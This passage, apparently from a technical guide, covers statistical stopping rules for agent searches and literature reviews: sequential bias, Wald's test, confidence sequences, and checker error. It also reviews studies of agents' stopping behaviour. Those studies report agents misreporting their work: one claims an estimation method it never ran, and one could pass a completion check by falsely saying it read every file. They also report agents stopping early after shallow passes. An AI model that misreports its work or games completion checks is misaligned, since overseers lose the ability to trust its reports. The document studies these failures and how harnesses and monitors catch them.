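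Some reviewers instead sample at the start, estimate the total number of relevant documents, and stop when they have found 95% of that estimate. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculated how this rule would perform with 500 relevant documents among 20,000 and a sample of 1,000. The estimate would be so low in 48% of cases that the reviewer stops before reaching 95% recall, and so high in 29% that the reviewer reads everything without reaching the stopping number.

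*Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) proposes standards for such rules. A rule should let the user set the recall target, give a confidence level that the search has met it, and have no settings that depend on knowing the results in advance. At 95% confidence, a rule should stop too early in no more than 5% of trials, whatever the collection or classifier. Callaghan and colleagues found that independent comparisons were missing. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues have since carried out a comparison and released the data as *Stopping method evaluation results*.

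### Why repeated testing breaks the guarantee

An ordinary 95% confidence level applies to one test on a sample whose size was fixed beforehand. An owner who tests after every batch and stops at the first good result gives a bad search several chances to pass.

Suppose the owner wants to show that the miss rate is below 1%. A sample of 299 items with no misses would show this, as would 473 items with one miss or 628 with two. If the true rate is exactly 1%, a search passes each of these tests about 5% of the time. But if the owner starts with 299 items and extends the sample to 473 and then 628 after each failure, the search will pass at one of the three stages about 9% of the time. Adding more stages would raise that figure further.

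Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, call this sequential bias. They illustrate it with a large collection in which every document is relevant and the target is 50% recall. Before the review, someone draws a random sample of n documents. The review stops as soon as it has reached half of that sample, because its estimated recall is then 50%. On average, its true recall at that point is only about

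½ × n/(n + 1)

With a sample of ten, that is 45%, and the review falls short of its target 62% of the time. The review is more likely to stop when the sampled documents happen to come up early, which is also when the estimate is too high.

The bias also affects a common practice in which reviewers sample the unread documents, stop if none is relevant, and otherwise use the sample to improve the search and try again. If 1% of the unread documents are relevant, a random sample of 300 will contain none of them 4.9% of the time. If the rate stays at 1% through ten rounds of changes, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten samples will contain no relevant documents.

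Each round therefore needs a new sample and a stricter test. The owner can't reuse a sample after showing its misses to the agent, because the agent will have corrected those particular misses. If the owner allows for ten rounds, each can use a tenth of the 5% allowed chance of error, or 0.5%. According to Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's figures, a clean sample then needs 528 items instead of 299 to show a miss rate below 1%.

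The hypergeometric test also has this weakness if the reviewer recalculates it after every document. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge that they did not formally correct for repeated testing, but they consider this a minor concern in practice because their simulated reviews rarely stopped too early. That result is partly due to when sampling began, because some reviews had already reached their target by then and could no longer stop too early.

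Lewis and colleagues avoid the bias by fixing the stopping point in advance. Before the search, someone examines random items until they have a set number of true instances, and hides these from the searcher. For 80% recall with 95% confidence, the search can stop when it has found all 14 hidden instances, 28 of 30, or 135 of 158. With 14, the search stops too early only if all of them are among the first 80% of instances it finds, and the chance of that is 0.8^14, or 4.4%.

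If 5% of items are instances, someone would have to examine about 280 items to get 14 instances. Using 14 takes the least work at the start, but a searcher that must find all 14 may have to continue long after reaching 80% recall. For one topic in the researchers' simulations on news articles, the most work needed in any of 100 reviews was 14 times as great with 14 hidden instances as with 30.

### Wald's sequential test

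The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War. It compares two hypotheses about the miss rate and allows a decision after every item. The owner might choose 0.5% as good enough and 2% as unacceptable. In the example, these rates mean 50 and 200 misses, or recall of 89% and 67%. The owner also chooses two error rates, α for rejecting a good search and β for accepting a bad one, here both 5%.

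The test keeps a running score, which starts at zero. Each item adds the logarithm of how much likelier that result is under the bad rate than under the good one:

- A clean item adds ln(0.98/0.995), or −0.0152.
- A miss adds ln(0.02/0.005), or +1.386.

The owner accepts the search if the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), or −2.94, and rejects it if the score rises to ln((1 − β)/α), or +2.94. Otherwise the owner checks another item.

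If no misses turn up, the score reaches −2.94 after 194 items. Each miss cancels out about 91 clean items, so a search with one miss needs about 285 clean items to pass. Three misses among the first 82 items are enough to reject a search.

A fixed sample with the same error rates would need 523 items, and the search would pass if the sample had five misses or fewer. The sequential test needs about 325 items on average if the true rate is 0.5% and about 205 if it is 2%, by Wald's approximations.

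A search with a miss rate of 2% or more would pass this check only about 5% of the time, so the guaranteed recall after passing is 67%. Passing after 194 clean items doesn't establish that the miss rate is 0.5%. If the sample size had been fixed at 194 in advance, the same result would support a stronger claim, that the miss rate is at most 1.5%. The claim here is weaker because the check can continue after a miss. At a 2% miss rate, about 2% of searches would pass with 194 clean items in a row, and about 3% would pass later.

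### Limits that hold at any stopping time

Wald's test requires the owner to choose two miss rates in advance and ends with a yes or a no. After each item checked, a confidence sequence gives a new range for the number of misses. In at least 95% of cases, every range in the sequence contains the true number. The owner can therefore check the range at any time and stop for any reason.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, build one for a finite collection as follows:

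1. Before sampling, assign a starting probability to every possible number of misses.
2. After each item, update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
3. Keep each number for which the starting probability divided by the current one is less than 20.

The 20 is 1/0.05, which gives 95% confidence. The guarantee holds for any starting probabilities, as long as every number gets a probability above zero and the owner doesn't adjust them after seeing data. The better the starting guesses, the narrower the range.

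If all numbers start out equally probable and the first n items are clean, the method amounts to replacing the 5% in the fixed test with 5%/(n + 1). The table applies it to the example with 400 instances found and 10,000 items unreported:

| Method | Most that could be missing after 300 clean items | Minimum recall | Clean items needed to guarantee 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample | 97 | 80% | 290 |
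| Confidence sequence, all numbers equally probable at first | 281 | 59% | 920 |
| Confidence sequence, starting from an expected miss rate of about 1% | 142 | 74% | 450 |

The fixed sample's limit is 97 instead of 99 here because the calculation allows for drawing without replacement. An owner who can commit to one sample of 300 should do so. A confidence sequence is better for an owner who watches the results as they come in and wants to be free to stop. *Confidence Sequences for Evaluating One-Phase Technology-Assisted Review* (Lewis, Gray and Noel, 2023) applies the method to legal document review.

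The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses sequential sampling for a different purpose, to set how many times each question is repeated in a test of a language model. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the institute's optstop, which keeps sampling where the estimated score is uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. In an example with 200 questions and ten planned repeats of each, optstop removed 57% to 97% of the trials across nine settings and led to the same overall conclusions.

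The aim of optstop is to estimate a score precisely, whether it is high or low, while a check sample has to show that misses are below a limit. The two problems are similar when scores are close to zero. A long run of failures then makes the estimate look precise even though a rare success may still come, so optstop samples more cautiously. A check sample nearly always has the same problem, because most of its items are clean.

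### When the checker misses things too

These calculations assume that the checker recognizes every true instance in the sample. If the checker catches a share s of them, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the limit on the miss rate by s. In the example, if the checker recognizes 80% of them, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%. Up to 125 instances could then be missing, and recall is at least 400/525, or 76%. False alarms by the checker can only make the limit higher than necessary.

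The 80% must be a minimum for every kind of instance. The instances left after a search are mostly the hard ones, and a checker's average can be much higher than its rate on those. In the earlier example of 50 obvious and 50 obscure calls, nearly all of the 41 calls still missing after two passes were obscure. A checker no better than one of those passes would recognize 50% of all the calls but only about 11% of the missing ones. Dividing the limit by the 50% average would double it, but it should be multiplied by about nine.

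If the checker shares a blind spot with the searcher, s is zero for the instances in that blind spot, and no sample size will reveal them. An agent that treats the in-house function as safe during the search will probably do so again during the check, so 1,940 clean verdicts would be no better evidence than 300 that the search missed none of these instances.

The checker should therefore work differently from the searcher. Because the sample is small, the owner can use a stronger model, a person, or a test that runs the code and tries to exploit each call. An agent may also do better on a small sample than on a whole repository, as the agents in *MExAS* did with sets of 100 documents, but reading more carefully doesn't help it find the kinds of problems it can't recognize.

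### Measuring the checker with planted instances

Seeding is one way to estimate s. The owner plants known instances among the sampled items, without telling the checker which ones they are, and counts how many the checker catches. These instances test only the checker, unlike the planted defects in Harlan Mills's proposal.

Suppose the checker catches 40 of 50 planted calls and finds nothing among the 300 real items. The estimate of s is 80%, but 50 plants are too few to be sure of that. To keep 95% confidence overall, the owner can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each of the two measurements. The checker's true catch rate could then be as low as 66%. Dividing the sample's upper limit of 1.22% by 0.66 gives a miss rate of up to about 1.8%. Up to 184 instances could be missing, and the minimum recall drops to 68%.

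Even that figure is too optimistic if the plants are easier to spot than the real misses. If the checker recognizes 80% of the plants but only 40% of the real misses, the limit should be about 250 missing instances, not 125, and the minimum recall 62%, not 76%. Plants can be too easy to spot because their author makes the flaw obvious or the inserted code looks different from the code around it.

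Real instances make better plants. The owner could make a separate copy of the repository and restore flaws that maintainers have fixed, or could use confirmed findings that only one of several passes reported. Those findings are harder to spot than average, but they may still be easier than the instances that every pass missed, because one pass did catch them.

Seeding also measures only the kinds of instance someone thought to plant. A checker that catches every planted database query may still miss every unsafe shell command. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make the same point about stress tests, in which an analyst alters relevant items, for example by rewording them, and counts how many the filter then misses. The result covers only the kinds of change the analyst chose.

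## Applying the rule and reporting the result

Either the model or the harness can apply a stopping rule while a search runs. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed 17 frameworks for building agents. In several common ones, including those from OpenAI and Anthropic, the model decides when to stop, and the loop ends when it replies without calling a tool. In others, such as Hugging Face's smolagents, the model also decides, but it has to call a special tool to finish.

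### Agents that judge correctly and search on

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tested whether agents stop searching when they can see that the search isn't finding anything useful. Seven agents answered questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, using a search tool and at most eight actions. The tool worked normally in some runs and returned irrelevant paragraphs in others, either throughout or for part of the run. After each result, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the result had been useful, so that the question could not influence the run itself.

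The agents called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most rarely stopped searching. After five such judgments in a row, Qwen3-8B answered on 1 of 292 questions, Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1 of 284. They usually searched until they ran out of actions. When the harness made Haiku answer after the fifth judgment, it answered 114 of the 284 questions correctly.

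The researchers then tried several ways of getting the agents to stop:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Permission to answer from memory | Two small models barely changed. Qwen3-8B often answered before the tool had recovered. |
| A stated budget with a countdown | On a failing tool, the three smallest models gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last action. |
| The rule "answer after five useless results in a row", in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed it. Two other open models did not. |
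| A price per search, added to the budget | The three smallest models still answered at the deadline. |
| A running count of useless results | The three smallest models did not stop on the count. |
| The five-result rule, enforced by the harness | Agents stopped after five useless results, and success rose. |

The enforced rule allowed the agent only to answer. It raised the success rates of the four open models and Haiku by 3 to 10 percentage points, averaged over six patterns of tool failure.

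A stated budget worked about as well as the enforced rule for most of the open models, and better for Qwen2.5-7B. But it made the small models stop at the deadline regardless of the evidence. When the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions, those models answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many calls to a failing tool and gained nothing. Under the enforced rule, the stopping point stayed the same. In all 14 tests, combining a stated budget with the enforced rule did no worse than either alone, within a margin of five percentage points.

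Most of these models were small, and none were among the strongest of late 2026. Claude Sonnet 5, tested on 100 questions, was the only one whose stopping partly followed the evidence without prompting, but it still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have ended the search.

The failures were simulated, and the researchers chose a limit of five because their tools recovered after at most three bad results. When a tool recovered only after five, the harness still enforced the unsuitable limit, which lowered the success rate of Qwen3-8B by 21 points and that of Qwen3-32B by 14.

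The task was question answering, so the five-result rule doesn't carry over to a sweep, where five clean files in a row can be normal. It is still useful to have the model judge each item and the harness decide when those judgments justify stopping.

Coding agents have a similar problem. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop: The Evidence-Action Gap in Coding Agents*, gave eight models repair tasks with obstacles such as a source folder the agent could not write to. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, the agents had enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs, after an average of seven or eight steps. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and 34.0% continued until the harness cut them off.

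Giving the agents a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions for using it, reduced that share to 6.7%. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, seldom used the tool. In a separate test, a monitor in the harness showed the model the accumulated evidence, and the model's handoff rate rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. But with the tool, ten runs gave up on temporary faults that a retry would have cleared. In a sweep, marking a file as unreachable serves the same purpose as a handoff, and the harness can require a set number of attempts first.

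### Refusing an early stop

A prompt can't restart an agent that has finished. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, therefore gave the final decision to a separate monitoring program. Their agent, running on GPT-5.5, tried to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. The monitor waits for the agent's results and sends a summary to a judge, another instance of GPT-5.5. The monitor can then leave the agent alone, send it a correction or reopen a run that the agent has ended.

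The monitor blocked the agent from stopping early in two runs. In one, it sent the agent back to try combinations it had skipped, then accepted the original model as the answer. In the other, the agent had tried to stop at a candidate whose score was too close to the original model's to count as an improvement. With prompts alone, the agent tended to write its report after a single shallow pass.

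The evidence is thin because the study covers only a few runs and doesn't measure how often a refusal leads to a better result. In the first run, the extra search changed nothing. The study does show that a harness can overrule an agent's decision to stop.

Claude Code can do this too, but the check has to use the right evidence. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that the model that checks after each turn whether the user's goal has been met reads only the conversation. It doesn't open files or run commands, so an agent could pass the check by wrongly saying it has read every file. A turn limit written into the goal relies on the same check. The user can instead install a script that runs whenever the agent finishes a turn. In a sweep, that script can count the unread files and send the agent back to work if any remain.

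*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes a more formal version. The agent submits a certificate of completion, and an ordinary program compares it with the task's requirements and a log that the agent can't alter.

### Naming an estimate without calculating it

An agent may also claim to have used a method it never ran, as Claude Sonnet 5 did with capture-recapture in the *Apodex Discovery* task. It had to estimate how many distinct high-value documents several sources held. After judging about 30 documents from each source, it assumed that each source held about 100. The three sources it could sample actually held 451, 463 and 1,498. The agent submitted an estimate of 108, with a range of 75 to 145, when the true total was 1,505.

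An automated critic flagged this from the log, without access to the correct answer, and the agent tried again with the critic's note. It drew 450 documents from one source, counted how many appeared once and how many appeared twice, and used Chao's formula to estimate the source's size. Its new total was 2,471, with a range of 2,129 to 2,813. The first answer was 93% too low and the second was 64% too high, and neither range included the true number.

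The note may also help in other tasks. Across 434 weak runs in ten environments, a second attempt with a critic's note scored 0.155 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers didn't compare this with a second attempt without a note, so some of the gain may be chance.

Having the harness calculate the estimate in a sweep rules out invented inputs, though not wrong assumptions.

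### When the draft stops changing

Some systems have an agent revise its answer until successive drafts are nearly the same. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tested this on 60 questions, using a small model to both write and criticize the answers. After each round, the program measured how much the draft's meaning had changed, and stopped after two small changes in a row.

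| Stopping rule | Tokens used, compared with six rounds | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Always run six rounds | Same | 0.670 |
| Stop after two small changes | 38% fewer | 0.666 |
| Return the first draft | 86% fewer | 0.700 |
| Pick the best round, using the scores | 170% more | 0.785 |

Stopping on small changes saved money without a clear loss of quality, but so did skipping the revisions. The last row shows that a better draft often existed, but the rule could not identify it. The questions had short answers, so revision might help more with longer answers.

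A stable draft is even weaker evidence of completeness in a sweep, because an agent's list of findings stops changing once it stops reading new material, even if many instances remain unfound.

### A procedure for a sweep

The owner should choose the rule before seeing any results. The forecasts for the sixth pass of the invented audit ranged from 1.5 to 4 new findings, so an owner who chose a method afterward could justify either stopping or continuing.

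1. Fix the target and the acceptable miss. Write down what counts as an instance, how many may remain, with what confidence, and what a true finding is worth. Set a hard budget at the same time.
2. List the units with a program, and have the harness mark them all as unread.
3. Run the passes. Each should start afresh, follow the same instructions and cover every unit. Plan on at least four before trusting an estimate.
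4. Merge duplicates, but keep a record of which passes reported each finding.
5. Confirm the findings, including those that only one pass reported. Use a person, or a test that runs the code.
6. Estimate by two methods that use different information, such as a growth curve for the order of new finds and Chao's formula for the repeats.
7. Apply the cost rule. If another pass is worth its cost, return to step 3.
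8. Draw a check sample from the items the agent did not report, if anyone will rely on the list being complete. The checker should work differently from the searcher.
9. Stop if the sample meets the target. Otherwise, use what it reveals to write new instructions and continue, then test the result on a new sample.

The hard budget stops the search if the other conditions never do. The harness should enforce it by keeping its own count of passes and money spent. The budget should also cover merging and checking, which can cost more than the passes. Anthropic recommends piloting a large run on a small part of the work to set a realistic budget.

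When the search ends, the harness should record which condition ended it, such as the cost rule, the budget, an error or a person's decision.

### The procedure applied to the invented audit

Suppose the owner confirms that 48 of the 60 findings are true. The false ones are mostly those that few passes reported:

| Number of passes that reported the finding | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
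| All findings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| True findings | 13 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 10 |

The five passes added 27, 9, 6, 4 and 2 true findings. For the sixth pass, Chao's formula now forecasts 1.9 true findings and the Musa-Okumoto curve 2.5. The owner had decided in advance to use the average, which is 2.2.

Of the 17 new findings from the last three passes, 12 were true. Each check cost $10, so confirming each true finding cost about $14, which leaves $26 of its $40 value. The sixth pass would return about $57 and cost $60, so the owner stops. Both methods favored another pass before anyone had checked the findings.

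The owner has also promised a customer, with 95% confidence, that no more than 20 unsafe calls remain among those on the list. A reviewer finds no unsafe calls in a random sample of 300 unreported ones, which puts the upper limit on the number remaining at 17, so the audit meets its target. The sample costs $3,000, more than the $1,920 that the 48 findings are worth. Without the promise, the owner could reasonably skip the sample and say so in the report.

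### Matching the rule to the task

| Task | When to stop | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical code sweep, such as replacing a deprecated function | When no listed place is unread or unsure, and the build and tests pass with the function deleted | Tools can list nearly every place, and the agent rarely misjudges one. More passes would add little. |
| Security audit | When every file has been read in several passes, another pass isn't worth its cost, and a search with a different model or method finds nothing worth pursuing | Reading a file doesn't reveal every flaw in it. One severe flaw can justify many passes, and similar passes share blind spots. |
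| Literature search for all relevant studies | When a random sample of the unread documents shows that the search has met its recall target | The collection is fixed and most of it is irrelevant. A good ranking avoids reading everything, and the sample tests whether the ranking missed a group. |

If a literature search only has to settle a question, it can stop when the evidence is strong enough to answer it, even if many studies remain unread.

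### A model closing statement

The harness should fill in as much of the closing statement as it can, because agents often leave out important parts. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, most Codex runs gave no warning that their lists might be incomplete. Chen, Zhao and colleagues collected handoff reports that nearly always named the obstacle, but 35.7% of the reports did not fully describe what the agent had done and verified.

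The statement should also break the results down by kind, because a total can hide a gap. In Srinivasan and Paragiri's study, two versions of the fire model had overall scores of 0.6774 and 0.6767. The version with the higher score had become much worse at predicting fires in boreal forests, while the other had barely changed there. An audit could likewise find most of the unsafe calls but hardly any of the unsafe shell commands.

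For the invented audit, the statement might read:

> The agent searched 400 files for calls that pass unchecked outside input to a function that can do damage with it. Input from configuration files that only an administrator can edit did not count. The agent made five passes with the same model and instructions and, according to the log, opened every file in every pass. It reported 60 distinct calls. A reviewer rejected 12 and confirmed 48 as unsafe: 29 database queries, 15 shell commands and 4 file operations. The attached list gives each unsafe call's location and the reason it is unsafe. Some unsafe calls probably remain. Four estimates of the total range from 50 to 62, which would mean that 2 to 14 are missing. These estimates cover only the kinds of call that this agent can recognize. A second reviewer checked 300 calls drawn at random from the 1,940 that the agent did not report, and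 found none that were unsafe. If this reviewer overlooked nothing, at most 17 of the 1,940 are unsafe, with 95% confidence, and the agent found at least 74% of the unsafe calls among these and the 60 it reported. The agent could not have found calls whose function names the program assembles while running, or calls in code that the build generates. It did not search third-party packages. Nobody ran the program to test whether an attacker could exploit the unsafe calls. The search stopped under the cost rule, after five of the ten passes in the budget, because a sixth pass would have cost $60 and had an expected value of $57. The check sample then met the target of no more than 20 missing calls. These results apply to the code as it stood during the audit, before any repairs.
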